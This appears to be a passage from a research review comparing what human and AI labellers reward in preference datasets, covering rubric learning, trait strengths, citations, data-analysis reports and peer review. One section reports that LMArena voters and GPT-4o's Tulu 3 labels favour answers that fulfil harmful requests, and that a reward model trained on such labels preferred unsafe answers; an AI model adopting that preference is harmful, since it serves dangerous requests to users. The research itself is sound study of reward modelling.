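Some preferences recur across the datasets. Labellers generally favour answers that are structured and address the question directly. In Community Alignment, answering directly with practical suggestions raises the predicted win rate by 36 points, while writing in prose instead of lists lowers it by 48.

Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some reverse between datasets. To compare the datasets on the same features, Movva and colleagues wrote down 12 and had GPT-5-mini mark which response showed more of each in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. A flippant joke improves a response's chances on Reddit and LMArena but hurts them in HH-RLHF. Reddit users and LMArena voters also like an informal tone, but in PRISM it carries the largest penalty of the 12 features. Reddit users favour a critical stance that stresses harms, while Community Alignment's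 annotators mark it down.

The Reddit result partly reflects why people upvote. Readers may upvote a joke under someone else's question because it entertained them, whereas PRISM participants asked the question themselves and are waiting for an answer. The same person could easily reward a joke on Reddit and penalise it in PRISM.

The conflict over refusals has more serious consequences. The autoencoders found a feature about refusing or complying in four of the datasets:

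| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points |
| Tulu 3 (AI labels) | Fulfils requests that break content rules instead of refusing | +10 points |

LMArena's voters dislike refusals more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues checked the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that most paired a correct refusal of a toxic request with an answer that complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the answer that complied. HH-RLHF's crowd workers and PKU-SafeRLHF's annotators tended to prefer refusals.

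GPT-4o's labels fall between those of these human groups. They favour compliance, like those of LMArena's voters, but apparently less strongly. The four features have different wordings and come from different pairs, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. One reason for GPT-4o's leaning is that its four aspects did not include harmlessness, and a refusal is likely to score badly on instruction-following.

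Other features in Tulu 3 may reflect the answers being compared rather than an AI's taste. The largest increase in win rate, 43 points, is for "coherent, fluent language", which doesn't appear among the features of the human-labelled sets. People presumably like coherent language too. It's more likely that Tulu 3's pool of models produced some incoherent answers, so its labels could measure a preference that would rarely show up in the other datasets.

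### Relabelling a thousand pairs

Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to test how much a few labels matter. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the LMArena pairs in which that feature was strongest. The two releases they drew on held about 240,000 pairs before filtering. They then trained one reward model on the original labels and another on the altered ones.

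Altering the model raised its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers. The altered model was still wrong more than half the time. Scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by less than the margin of error.

The prompts and responses were identical in both runs, so the labels alone caused the change. This is good evidence that a labeller's attitude to one kind of request can carry through to a trained model's verdicts. It is weaker evidence of the usual effect of changing labellers, because the researchers picked the pairs most likely to matter and reversed the preference in every one.

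The same swap also changed LMArena's leaderboard. Ratings shifted by at least 50 points for 16 of 30 chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### General criteria hide the differences

How different two datasets look also depends on how specific the criteria are. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five of the datasets, taking ten criteria per dataset from each method. Of the 50 criteria from each, 43 of their own and 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted the labels. When they put both sets into one regression, the counts were 34 and 21, so each method found things the other missed.

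Inverse Constitutional AI tended to produce broad principles, such as addressing the request "with creativity and clarity" for LMArena. It missed LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers and for headings and bold type. An evaluator who read only the broad principles could conclude that these voters and HH-RLHF's crowd workers wanted much the same thing.

### The PReMISE audit

Roy and colleagues, at Amazon, examine complete rubrics instead of single features. They learned rubrics from 1,000 pairs in each of four datasets: HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3, UltraFeedback and Arena-Expert-5K (a selection of expert conversations from the Arena website). They describe all four as human-preference data, but GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. Their audit therefore unintentionally compares one AI-labelled dataset with three human-labelled ones.

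In this method, a language model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses in a pair differ. The program then merges similar criteria over several rounds and keeps about 20. An optional step, preference repair, discards criteria on which the chosen response doesn't beat the rejected one often enough.

Several of their measures allow the datasets to be compared:

- **Applicability** is the average share of a rubric's criteria that are relevant to a prompt. If 8 of 20 criteria are relevant to the vitamin D question, its applicability is 40%. Roy and colleagues measure this on the rubric's source dataset and on a different one. A large gap means that the criteria are specific to the source.
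- **Effective dimensionality** estimates how many independent things the criteria measure. A judge scores responses on every criterion, and the program calculates what share p of the variation in scores lies along each independent direction. The measure is exp(−Σ p ln p). Two unrelated criteria that vary equally have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, which gives 2. If they nearly always rise and fall together, the shares might be 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 1.4.
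- **Preference accuracy** is another name for reconstruction accuracy, here on 3,000 pairs that the rubric writer hadn't seen.

The table gives the results for rubrics after preference repair, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge for the accuracy columns.

| Source of rubric | Applicability, own prompts | Applicability, other prompts | Effective dimensionality | Accuracy with rubric | Accuracy without |
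|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Expert-5K | 58.1% | 28.2% | 15 | 58.5% | 56.9% |
| HelpSteer3 | 34.6% | 31.4% | 14 | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 47.3% | 41.9% | 14 | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| UltraFeedback (AI labels) | 34.0% | 26.4% | 11 | 82.7% | 82.0% |

Arena-Expert-5K, a human-labelled set, is the outlier on applicability. The share of prompts its criteria apply to is 30 percentage points lower on another dataset than on its own, compared with 3 to 8 points lower for the other sets. Criteria from the three human-labelled sets were tested on UltraFeedback prompts, and UltraFeedback's criteria on HH-RLHF prompts, so the gaps aren't strictly comparable. Applicability also depends only on the prompt, not on who labelled the answers. Experts ask technical questions, and a criterion requiring runnable code has little to do with a question about vitamins.

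UltraFeedback has the lowest effective dimensionality, but its rubric scored 15 before preference repair. After another of the audit's repairs, which makes the criteria harder to exploit, it scored 13, against 14 to 16 for the human-labelled sets. The low score may mean that GPT-4 rewarded fewer separate qualities. Pairs in which one answer is better in nearly every respect would also lower the score, because scores on different criteria would then rise and fall together.

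The datasets differ most clearly in how often the judge reproduced their labels. It matched 82.7% of GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback and at most 69.8% of the labels in any human-labelled set. But the rubrics added less than two points on any of the four sets, and the judge reached 82.0% on UltraFeedback without one. AgentEval writes criteria from a task description without seeing any preferences, yet a regression on scores for its four criteria predicted 79.9% of UltraFeedback's labels and 59.5% to 66.1% of those in the human-labelled sets.

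GPT-4's labels are therefore easier to predict, but that doesn't mean they rest on different criteria. The judge is also a language model, so it may favor the same responses as GPT-4. More consistent labels or easier pairs could also explain the difference, as they could for Auto-Rubric's higher recovery rate on UltraFeedback.

### Reading the four rubrics

The wording of the rubrics varies as much among the human-labelled sets as between them and UltraFeedback. Before preference repair, all four rubrics include a criterion that the answer should come first. The Arena-Expert-5K rubric also calls for exact figures, comparison tables and correct technical terms. The HH-RLHF rubric has criteria that the chatbot should not facilitate harm and should give its reason first when it refuses. The HelpSteer3 rubric discourages bullet points, as well as changes that the user didn't request.

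Under UltraFeedback's rubric, answers should follow instructions closely and admit uncertainty early. The second criterion could reflect a real difference between AI and human labellers, since people in HH-RLHF, PRISM and LMArena all tend to penalise answers that hedge or express uncertainty. But the criterion also closely resembles the definition of honesty that Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4.

These lists should also be read with care because the program ranks criteria partly by how often they separate two responses, whichever one wins. The listed criteria are therefore closer to what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences than to expressed ones. The distinction matters most for UltraFeedback, where DeepSeek-V3's accuracy was 82.0% without a rubric and 73.4% with the unrepaired rubric. Repairing the rubric raised it to 82.7%, whereas repair added less than two points on the human-labelled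 sets. Some of the criteria that best describe how UltraFeedback's answers differ evidently predict GPT-4's preferences poorly.

### Pairs, platforms and people

Neither study measures exactly how much of the variation comes from prompts, responses, platform or population. The best evidence on population comes from Community Alignment, where many people judged answers from the same model on the same platform. Movva and colleagues let each feature's β differ between annotators and estimated how much it varied. The most divisive feature was using prose instead of lists, with an average β of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. They estimate that 18% of annotators preferred prose.

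The other features divided people less. Mentions of sustainability had an average β of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22, which implies that about 10% of annotators favoured them. Attitudes to sustainability also varied significantly with country and politics. Some of this variation may be due to the questions people asked, because the labellers in PRISM and Community Alignment also supplied the prompts, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out.

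The 34-point penalty for sustainability arose because a model instructed to vary its values brought up the environment with people who wanted other advice. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. In one pair, someone asked what to wear to a formal event, and one of the answers recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet. The penalty therefore doesn't show that these annotators don't care about the environment, and three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

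On this evidence, the pairs and the platform probably explain more of the contrast between datasets than the labellers' backgrounds do. Within Community Alignment, most people leaned the same way even on the most divisive feature, whereas preferences can reverse from one dataset to another. The factors are hard to separate completely because each platform attracts its own population. For example, people who visit a website to test chatbots may be unusually keen to see what the chatbots will agree to write.

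Differences in the pairs also affect reward models. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on 10,000 pairs each from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, Reddit and UltraFeedback, then tested them all on one relabelled set of UltraFeedback pairs. The models' accuracy differed partly because of how well their training pairs covered the kinds of comparison in the test. A model can therefore do badly on another dataset's labels without having learned opposing criteria.

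A comparison of one human-labelled dataset with one AI-labelled dataset is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of the label source. Suppose a researcher compares GPT-4o's labels in Tulu 3 with HH-RLHF and finds that the AI is more willing than people to reward compliance with harmful requests. If the researcher had used LMArena instead of HH-RLHF, the AI would have looked more cautious than people. The comparison between HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback has the same problem. Their rubrics would have to differ more than those of human-labelled datasets usually differ from each other before the labeller became the likely explanation.

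## When humans and AI label the same pairs, do they reward the same qualities?

When people and an AI model label the same pairs, differences between their labels can't be due to different prompts or responses. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiPref, a dataset of such labels. Each of its roughly 10,000 pairs has two labels from experts, two from non-experts and one from GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024. The prompts come from older collections of chatbot conversations, and language models wrote new responses to them.

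### Measuring how strongly a labeller rewards a trait

Findeis and colleagues compare these labels using 40 traits that they chose in advance, such as being more verbose or using more formal language. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, marks which response shows more of each trait, or notes that the trait doesn't separate them. Gemini doesn't see the preference labels. A program then calculates how closely the marks for a trait match a labeller's choices:

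strength = κ × coverage

Coverage, which Findeis and colleagues call relevance, is the share of pairs in which one response has more of the trait. κ is Cohen's kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%, because Gemini receives the responses in shuffled order. It therefore equals 2p − 1, where p is how often the labeller chose the response with more of the trait, among the pairs where one response has more.

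Suppose one answer has more bold text in 40 of 100 pairs, and a labeller picks that answer in 30 of those 40. Then p is 0.75, κ is 0.5 and coverage is 0.4, so the strength is 0.2. A negative strength means the labeller tends to choose the answer with less of the trait. Strength is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the trait caused the choice.

Multiplying κ by coverage stops rare traits from dominating. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from Arena, one response was more offensive than the other in only 70. Voters chose the more offensive one so often that κ was 0.74, but the trait's strength was 0.005. Structured formatting had a κ of 0.24 but separated the responses in 7,082 pairs, which gave it a strength of 0.17.

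### Same directions, different strengths

Findeis and colleagues split the expert labels into two sets that each cover every pair, and did the same with the non-expert labels. The table shows both sets for the five traits on which the labellers differed most. The last two columns show the average human strength divided by GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo | Experts ÷ AI | Non-experts ÷ AI |
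|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Every group leans the same way on every trait, tending to choose the longer, more formal and more heavily formatted answer. GPT-4 Turbo does this most strongly and the experts least. Two sets of labels from the same kind of person never differ by more than 0.02, so most of the gaps between groups are too large to be sampling error.

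The gaps are still quite small in practice. One response is more verbose than the other in 96% of MultiPref pairs. The strengths imply that GPT-4 Turbo chose the more verbose response in about 70% of those pairs, the non-experts in about 69% and the experts in about 66%. All three groups would probably have preferred GPT-4's longer answer about vitamin D to Falcon's two sentences.

For each of the other 35 traits, the gap between the highest and lowest strength is no more than about 0.06. Even a gap that small can be a large relative difference, because many of these traits have low strengths. Factual correctness has a strength of only 0.07 in the combined human labels, so GPT-4 Turbo could reward it almost twice as strongly as people do, or hardly at all, and the trait would still be left out of the table.

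### Simpler rules or noisier labels?

Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo may follow simpler rules than people do, and that non-experts may follow simpler rules than experts. If a labeller mostly rewards length and formatting, those traits will have high strengths. An expert who also checks whether the code runs will sometimes choose the shorter answer, which lowers those strengths.

Another possibility is that people give these traits the same weight as GPT-4 Turbo but label less consistently. They get tired, misread an answer or click the wrong button. Suppose each label flips at random with probability e. The share of pairs in which the labeller chooses the response with more of the trait changes from p to p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and kappa becomes

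2[p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e] − 1 = (1 − 2e)(2p − 1)

Random flips therefore multiply every kappa by 1 − 2e. Coverage stays the same because Gemini's marks don't depend on the preference labels, so the flips scale every strength by the same factor. With e at 10%, a strength of 0.38 falls to 0.30 and one of 0.17 to 0.14.

If noise alone explained the difference, dividing the experts' strengths by GPT-4 Turbo's would give the same ratio for every trait. Four of the five ratios are fairly close together, between 0.74 and 0.83. Their average of 0.79 corresponds to an error rate of about 10.5%, on top of any noise in GPT-4 Turbo's own labels. Formality's ratio of 0.62 would require an error rate of 19%.

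An error rate of 10.5% isn't high for people. If two experts would ideally make the same choices but each erred that often, they would agree on 81% of pairs. The experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues agreed on only 71.4%. Their task was different and probably harder, but their disagreement suggests that ordinary human inconsistency is large enough to produce the gap.

Noise could also partly explain which traits are in the table. If noise shrinks every strength by the same proportion, the strongest traits will show the largest absolute gaps. Verbosity, conciseness, structure and bold text are four of the five strongest traits in the combined human labels (the other is giving more examples). Formality isn't among the ten strongest, so noise alone wouldn't explain why it's in the table.

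But there are three reasons to doubt the formality figure. First, Gemini's formality ratings may be unreliable. In a separate comparison of chatbots, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as more formal than GPT-4o's (strength +0.17), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same answers as less formal (−0.26). Second, Findeis and colleagues report a strength of 0.08 for formality in the combined human labels, which is lower than in any of the four separate sets. Third, picking the five largest of 40 gaps tends to favour traits whose gaps are exaggerated by chance.

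The non-experts' labels fit the noise explanation less well. Non-experts reward length almost as much as GPT-4 Turbo does, with ratios of 0.97 and 0.98, but their ratios for bold text and formality are only 0.79 and 0.74. A single error rate can't easily produce both results. Non-experts may care as much as GPT-4 Turbo about length and somewhat less about appearance. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two length measures, verbosity and conciseness, are near opposites and hardly count as separate evidence.

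Gemini may also identify traits much as GPT-4 Turbo does, which would raise the AI's strengths even if its taste were no different from people's. Two of the researchers checked Gemini's marks on ten traits and agreed with 88% of them on average, including 95% for verbosity and 89% for structure. They didn't check bold text, which is easy to count, or formality, which different language models may well judge alike.

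For experts, then, noise could explain most of the difference, and the table gives little reason to think that GPT-4 Turbo follows simpler rules. Asking the same experts to label some pairs twice would measure their error rate directly and so settle much of the question.

"Noise" here can also include real differences between people. Each set of expert labels comes from many annotators who labelled different pairs. If some of them like formatting and others dislike it, their combined labels will show a weak preference even if each person is consistent.

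### Two rubrics from the same pairs

Findeis and colleagues also ran Inverse Constitutional AI on 1,000 MultiPref pairs, once with expert labels and once with non-expert labels. Three criteria passed the filter for the experts and five for the non-experts, and no criterion appeared in both lists. The experts' criteria included practical tips and strategies, while the non-experts' included a structured breakdown and more varied vocabulary.

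Both lists mostly ask for more detail, and measuring fixed traits on the same 1,000 pairs showed that both groups rewarded verbosity, confident statements and examples. So the wording of rubrics can suggest different preferences even when the labellers have similar ones and judge identical pairs. The experiment didn't include a rubric learned from GPT-4 Turbo's labels, which would have directly tested whether rubrics depend on who supplied the labels.

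### Citations in research answers

The strengths in MultiPref concern general chatbot requests and mostly visible features such as length. On specialised tasks, people and AI models differ in ways that random errors can't explain.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, examine answers that cite their sources in response to scientific questions. They use 12,249 pairs from SciArena, judged by 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, judged by people from a pool of 31 who had PhDs or were studying for them. Four open models labelled the same pairs: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B, which its developers trained specifically to judge responses. Each model labelled every pair twice, once with the answers in each order.

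For each dataset, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts which answer wins from several differences between the two answers. One is the number of citations. Another is citation diversity, which they measure as

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2. An answer with three citations to one source and one to another also has four citations, but its diversity is only 0.81. The regression also takes account of length and of how much of each answer's content is missing from the other.

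Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in an answer's chance of winning when a difference between the two answers grows by one standard deviation. On SciArena, people slightly preferred more diverse citations (+1.8) but fewer citations overall (−3.5). The AI judges rewarded diversity more strongly (+5.2 to +7.5) but disagreed about the number of citations. Skywork penalised a higher count by 12.8 points and Llama by 2.1, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference.

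On ResearchQA, some answers had a numbered citation with no matching entry in the reference list, or listed a reference that the text never cited. People penalised these mismatches by 10.1 points and a higher citation count by 6.5 points. The AI judges showed no comparable penalty for either.

Noise in the human labels would make people's preferences look weaker than the AI judges', as in MultiPref. Here people showed the stronger preference, so noise can't explain the difference. The size of the effects is uncertain because there are few ResearchQA pairs, but the penalty for mismatches makes sense, since a missing reference may mean that the chatbot invented the source.

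People could open the cited sources but the AI judges couldn't, which may explain some of the difference in how they treated citations. Giving an AI labeller a search tool might reduce that difference. But the AI judges could have found mismatched citations just by comparing the citation numbers in the text with the list below it, and their prompt told them to consider whether citations were used appropriately.

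Hou and colleagues then introduced errors into the reference lists in ResearchQA and left the answers unchanged. Shuffling the words in titles or changing the publication years lowered the AI judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Incorrect past years lowered it more than future years, although a future date is the more obvious error. Swapping web addresses between references, which would mislead anyone who clicked on them, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points.

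The human labels would therefore support the criterion that every citation should have a matching reference, while the AI labels might not. But a rubric writer would have to notice this pattern in a minority of pairs, and both sets of labels could easily lead to the same general instruction to cite sources well.

The results for length, like those for refusals, depend on the dataset. On SciArena, people had no significant preference about length, while Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. On ResearchQA, people favoured longer answers by 21.4 points, compared with 5.9 to 11.2 for Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

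### Data analyses judged by the people who asked for them

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI judgments of much longer pieces of work. Users of the DSArena website upload their own data and a question about it. Two AI agents then analyse the data and write reports with figures, tables and conclusions, and the user picks the better analysis without knowing which model produced it. Three recent models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, judged 500 of these pairs in the same blind format.

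Each AI judge agreed with the user on 66% to 67% of pairs. To see where the disagreements came from, the researchers counted how often the user and the judges each chose the analysis with more of a given feature, leaving out ties.

| Analysis with | Users chose it | AI judges chose it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
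| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

In a tool call, the agent uses another program, for example to run code. The gaps for words and tables were much smaller, at 2.9 and 1.6 points.

The noise calculation also applies here, because random errors pull every percentage towards 50%. For running time, tool calls and files, the users' percentages are between 59% and 69% as far from 50% as the AI judges'. An extra error rate of around 17% among users would produce roughly that pattern, so those three gaps could arise without any difference in taste. But for figures and pages, the users' percentages are 2.5 to 3 times as far from 50% as the judges', which random errors by users could not cause.

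Users may find charts more useful. They want an answer to their own question, and Sun and colleagues suggest that users are looking for the main findings rather than checking the whole method. The AI judges' written explanations more often mention validation, consistent numbers and statistical support. In one pair about survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes for something to happen, the user chose the report with better charts. All three judges chose the other report, and two mentioned that it correctly handled cases in which the event hadn't happened by the end of the study.

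In 37 pairs, the AI judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. They chose the more correct report in 67.6% to 78.4% of cases, while users chose it in only 40.5%. This gap doesn't clearly show that human and AI values conflict. The AI judges decided which report was more correct, so it isn't surprising that they usually preferred it, and nobody else checked whether they were right. With only 37 pairs, the users' 40.5% is also statistically compatible with no preference either way.

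Even if the AI judges were right about correctness, the users may have wanted a correct report and failed to recognise it. When users in the full dataset gave reasons for their votes, they cited accuracy 48.5% of the time and better charts 31.8% of the time. People who upload data for an AI to analyse may not know how to spot a mistake in a survival analysis. A rubric writer would see only that they chose the report with better charts, and might list good charts as the criterion when the users thought they were rewarding accuracy.

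The disagreements also changed how the agents ranked. Sun and colleagues ranked the agents separately from the users' votes and from each judge's votes on the same 500 pairs. The correlation with the users' ranking was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna, where 1 would mean identical order.

One response is to use each source for what it judges best. Sun and colleagues propose training reward models on human choices, which reflect usefulness and clear presentation, together with automated checks or AI judgements of statistical rigour. *Hybrid Preferences*, which introduced MultiPref, describes a related way of learning which pairs to send to people and which to an AI model. The DSArena results suggest sending a pair to a person if the responses differ mainly in whether a chart helps the reader. If they differ mainly in statistical method, an AI model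 or a statistician might be a better judge than an ordinary user.

### Reviewers who combine the same criteria differently

All of these comparisons infer what labellers value from their choices. Peer review shows this more directly, because reviewers score each criterion separately and then give an overall score. *Learning What Evaluators Value* compares about 27,800 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, with a similar number of reviews of the same papers from each of two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and the paper overall from 1 to 10.

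Reviewers may not use fixed weights to combine the three scores into an overall score. For example, a brilliant idea may be worth little in a paper with a broken proof. The analysis therefore assumes only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. It then finds the function meeting this condition that best fits each group's reviews, with a penalty for departing from fixed weights if the data support them.

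The average squared difference between the human function and GPT-4o's was 0.97, or a typical gap of about one point on the ten-point scale. For Llama it was 5.16, or about 2.3 points. So a human reviewer and Llama could give a paper the same scores for soundness, presentation and contribution and still differ by two points in their overall rating.

The functions also differed in shape. With the other two scores held at 2 or at 3, each step up in presentation raised the human overall score by roughly the same amount. For GPT-4o, each step raised the overall score by less than the one before when the other scores were 2, and by more when they were 3. This difference is uncertain because GPT-4o used only part of the range for its criterion scores.

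The reviews are also a check on whether AI labellers are more consistent than people. Reviews with identical criterion scores can have different overall scores, so even the best-fitting function leaves some error. That error was 0.32 for GPT-4o, 1.14 for Llama and 1.25 for people. GPT-4o was much more consistent than the human reviewers, which fits the noise explanation for MultiPref. But Llama was only slightly more consistent than people, even though one model wrote all of its reviews and thousands of people wrote the human ones.

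Both models date from 2024, and a current model might be closer to human reviewers or further away. In 75,859 human reviews from ICLR 2026, raising one criterion by a point added about 0.4 to the overall score when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. A rubric with one fixed weight for each criterion can't represent this difference. If such a rubric fits human labels worse than AI labels, people may care about the same criteria but combine them in a more complicated way.

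### Upvotes and direct choices

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report the widest gap between people and AI models in *Too Good to Be Real?*, although their data are the furthest from preference labels. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and sorted the answers to each question into four levels by number of votes. For 900 of the questions, they asked models from the DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama families to write an answer aimed at each level. They use "AI preference" mainly to mean how these answers change as the target level rises.

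DeepSeek-V3.2, which also wrote some of the AI answers, scored every answer on logic (claims, evidence and reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (style and memorable phrasing). In answers meant to get more votes, the models added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step arguments. Among real answers, logic had a weak negative correlation with votes, while affect and expression had stronger positive correlations.

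The researchers then trained a small program to predict an answer's level from its scores and tested whether a rule learned from one kind of answer worked on the other. A correlation of 1 means the program put the answers to a question in exactly the right order.

| Program learned from | Tested on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI answers | 0.947 |
| Real answers | AI answers | 0.759 |
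| AI answers | Real answers | −0.073 |

The qualities that attract votes on real answers also predict the target level of AI answers quite well. The models therefore seem to capture the link between votes and both emotion and style. But they add so much explicit reasoning that a program trained on their answers learns mostly to detect that reasoning, and it does no better than guessing on real answers.

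Asking the models to judge gave similar results. When they ranked real answers to the same question, the correlation with votes ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude. A program using the three kinds of scores reached 0.36, but unlike the models, it had learned from real votes.

Votes depend partly on when someone posted an answer, who that person was and how many readers the website sent there, so this result doesn't show that people dislike what the models wrote. Zhang and colleagues treat votes as a sign of engagement rather than a direct measure of preference. They also asked 100 people to compare AI answers with real ones. In 93.3% of 134 pairs, people thought the real answer was more likely to have been written by a human. But when asked which answer they would like or endorse, they chose the AI answer in 60.4% of pairs.

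So people can appear to share or reject the AI's preferences, depending on how researchers ask. Although both would be learning from human preferences, a rubric writer that learned from the votes might recommend emotion and memorable phrases, while one that learned from the direct comparisons might recommend clear reasoning and complete explanations.

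## How much do the criteria depend on the model that writes or applies them?

When Xie and colleagues learned a rubric from GPT-4's labels instead of people's, the average accuracy of each judge using it changed by at most 1.4 points. Whether that is small depends on how much accuracy changes when the labels stay the same and only the language model changes. Another model might write different criteria from the same pairs, or interpret the same criterion differently.

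### Three jobs for a language model

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) separate three jobs that Inverse Constitutional AI usually gives to a single model. The discoverer, or rubric writer, proposes criteria from labelled pairs. The annotator takes one criterion and one pair, and votes for response A, response B or "not applicable". The executor produces the final verdict. It is usually a judge model that reads the whole rubric and both responses, and how it weighs the criteria against each other cannot be observed.

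An executor can also be a simple rule applied to the annotator's votes. Majority vote picks the response with more votes. Priority vote follows the criterion that matched the most labels in training, out of those that apply to the pair.

Suppose a rubric has five criteria and an annotator applies them to the vitamin D answers:

| Criterion | Accuracy in training | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question at once | 72% | Falcon |
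| Explains the reasons | 66% | GPT-4 |
| Includes practical tips | 63% | GPT-4 |
| Suggests professional advice | 60% | Not applicable, since both do |
| Covers more relevant factors | 58% | GPT-4 |

GPT-4's answer wins by three votes to one under majority vote, but Falcon's wins under priority vote because the most accurate criterion favours it. The rubric doesn't specify which rule to use, and a judge model may use neither.

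The votes can also change if another annotator decides that GPT-4's answer is just as direct and marks the top criterion as not applicable. Priority vote would then move on to the criterion about reasons and pick GPT-4's answer too. So the verdict can depend on how the model reads one phrase, even when the rule for combining votes is fixed.

### Six models apply the same criteria

Clifford and colleagues used three datasets of human choices (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) and six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. To compare the models as annotators, they had all six vote on ten criteria written by each model.

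Two different models agreed on whether a criterion applied to a pair of responses 82.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for one model run twice. When both found that it did, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for one model run twice and 50% for guessing.

A single model changed its vote in almost a fifth of cases, even with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Most of the disagreement between models is therefore no greater than a model's disagreement with itself.

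A rough calculation separates this noise from real differences in reading. Suppose each model has a settled reading of every criterion and departs from it at random with probability e. One model run twice then agrees with itself in a share (1 − e)² + e² of cases. Setting this to 0.805 gives (1 − 2e)² = 0.61. If the settled readings of two models agree in a share q of cases, then

2 × 0.722 − 1 = 0.61 × (2q − 1)

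which makes q about 0.86. On these assumptions, two models really differ on about one vote in seven.

The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average. It agreed with the others in only 65% to 67% of cases, while DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-4o agreed with one another in 78% to 80%, close to the 80.5% agreement when the same model was run repeatedly. The stronger models may be more consistent with themselves than the average, so they could still differ somewhat in how they read the criteria.

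### Combining the votes

Clifford and colleagues used rubrics of 30 criteria for the executors, and one model did every job in each run. The table shows averages over 18 combinations of dataset and model. "Refined" means ICAI+, their improved way of writing criteria.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with judge, original | Agreement with judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
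| Judge with full rubric | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With the original criteria, the judge and the majority vote picked different winners in more than a quarter of pairs. Clifford and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the decision depends on the model applying the criteria.

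Some of that disagreement probably arises because many of the original criteria were very narrow, such as preferring more specific hashtags. Based on the coverage figures, only about 5 of the 30 criteria applied to an average pair. When the votes tie, majority vote effectively guesses by picking whichever response comes first, whereas a judge model given the same unhelpful rubric can fall back on its own preferences.

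ICAI+ handles narrow criteria by dropping some and refining others. It tests each candidate on up to 100 labelled pairs and soon drops those that rarely apply or that match too few labels (usually fewer than 55%). If a criterion does only slightly better than that, ICAI+ shows the model that writes the criteria some pairs where the criterion matched the label and some where it didn't, and asks for a more precise version. The new version often contains an exception. For example, one favours concrete details except when the user has asked for brevity.

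After refinement, about 15 of the 30 criteria applied to an average pair. Refinement raised the accuracy of majority vote by 3.9 points, but the judge's by only 1.0. The judge had evidently been making up for the weak criteria, so part of its accuracy with the original rubric came from its own preferences. After refinement, it still disagreed with majority vote on 21.6% of pairs. Some of this disagreement could be noise, but the study doesn't report how often the judge would change its verdict if asked again.

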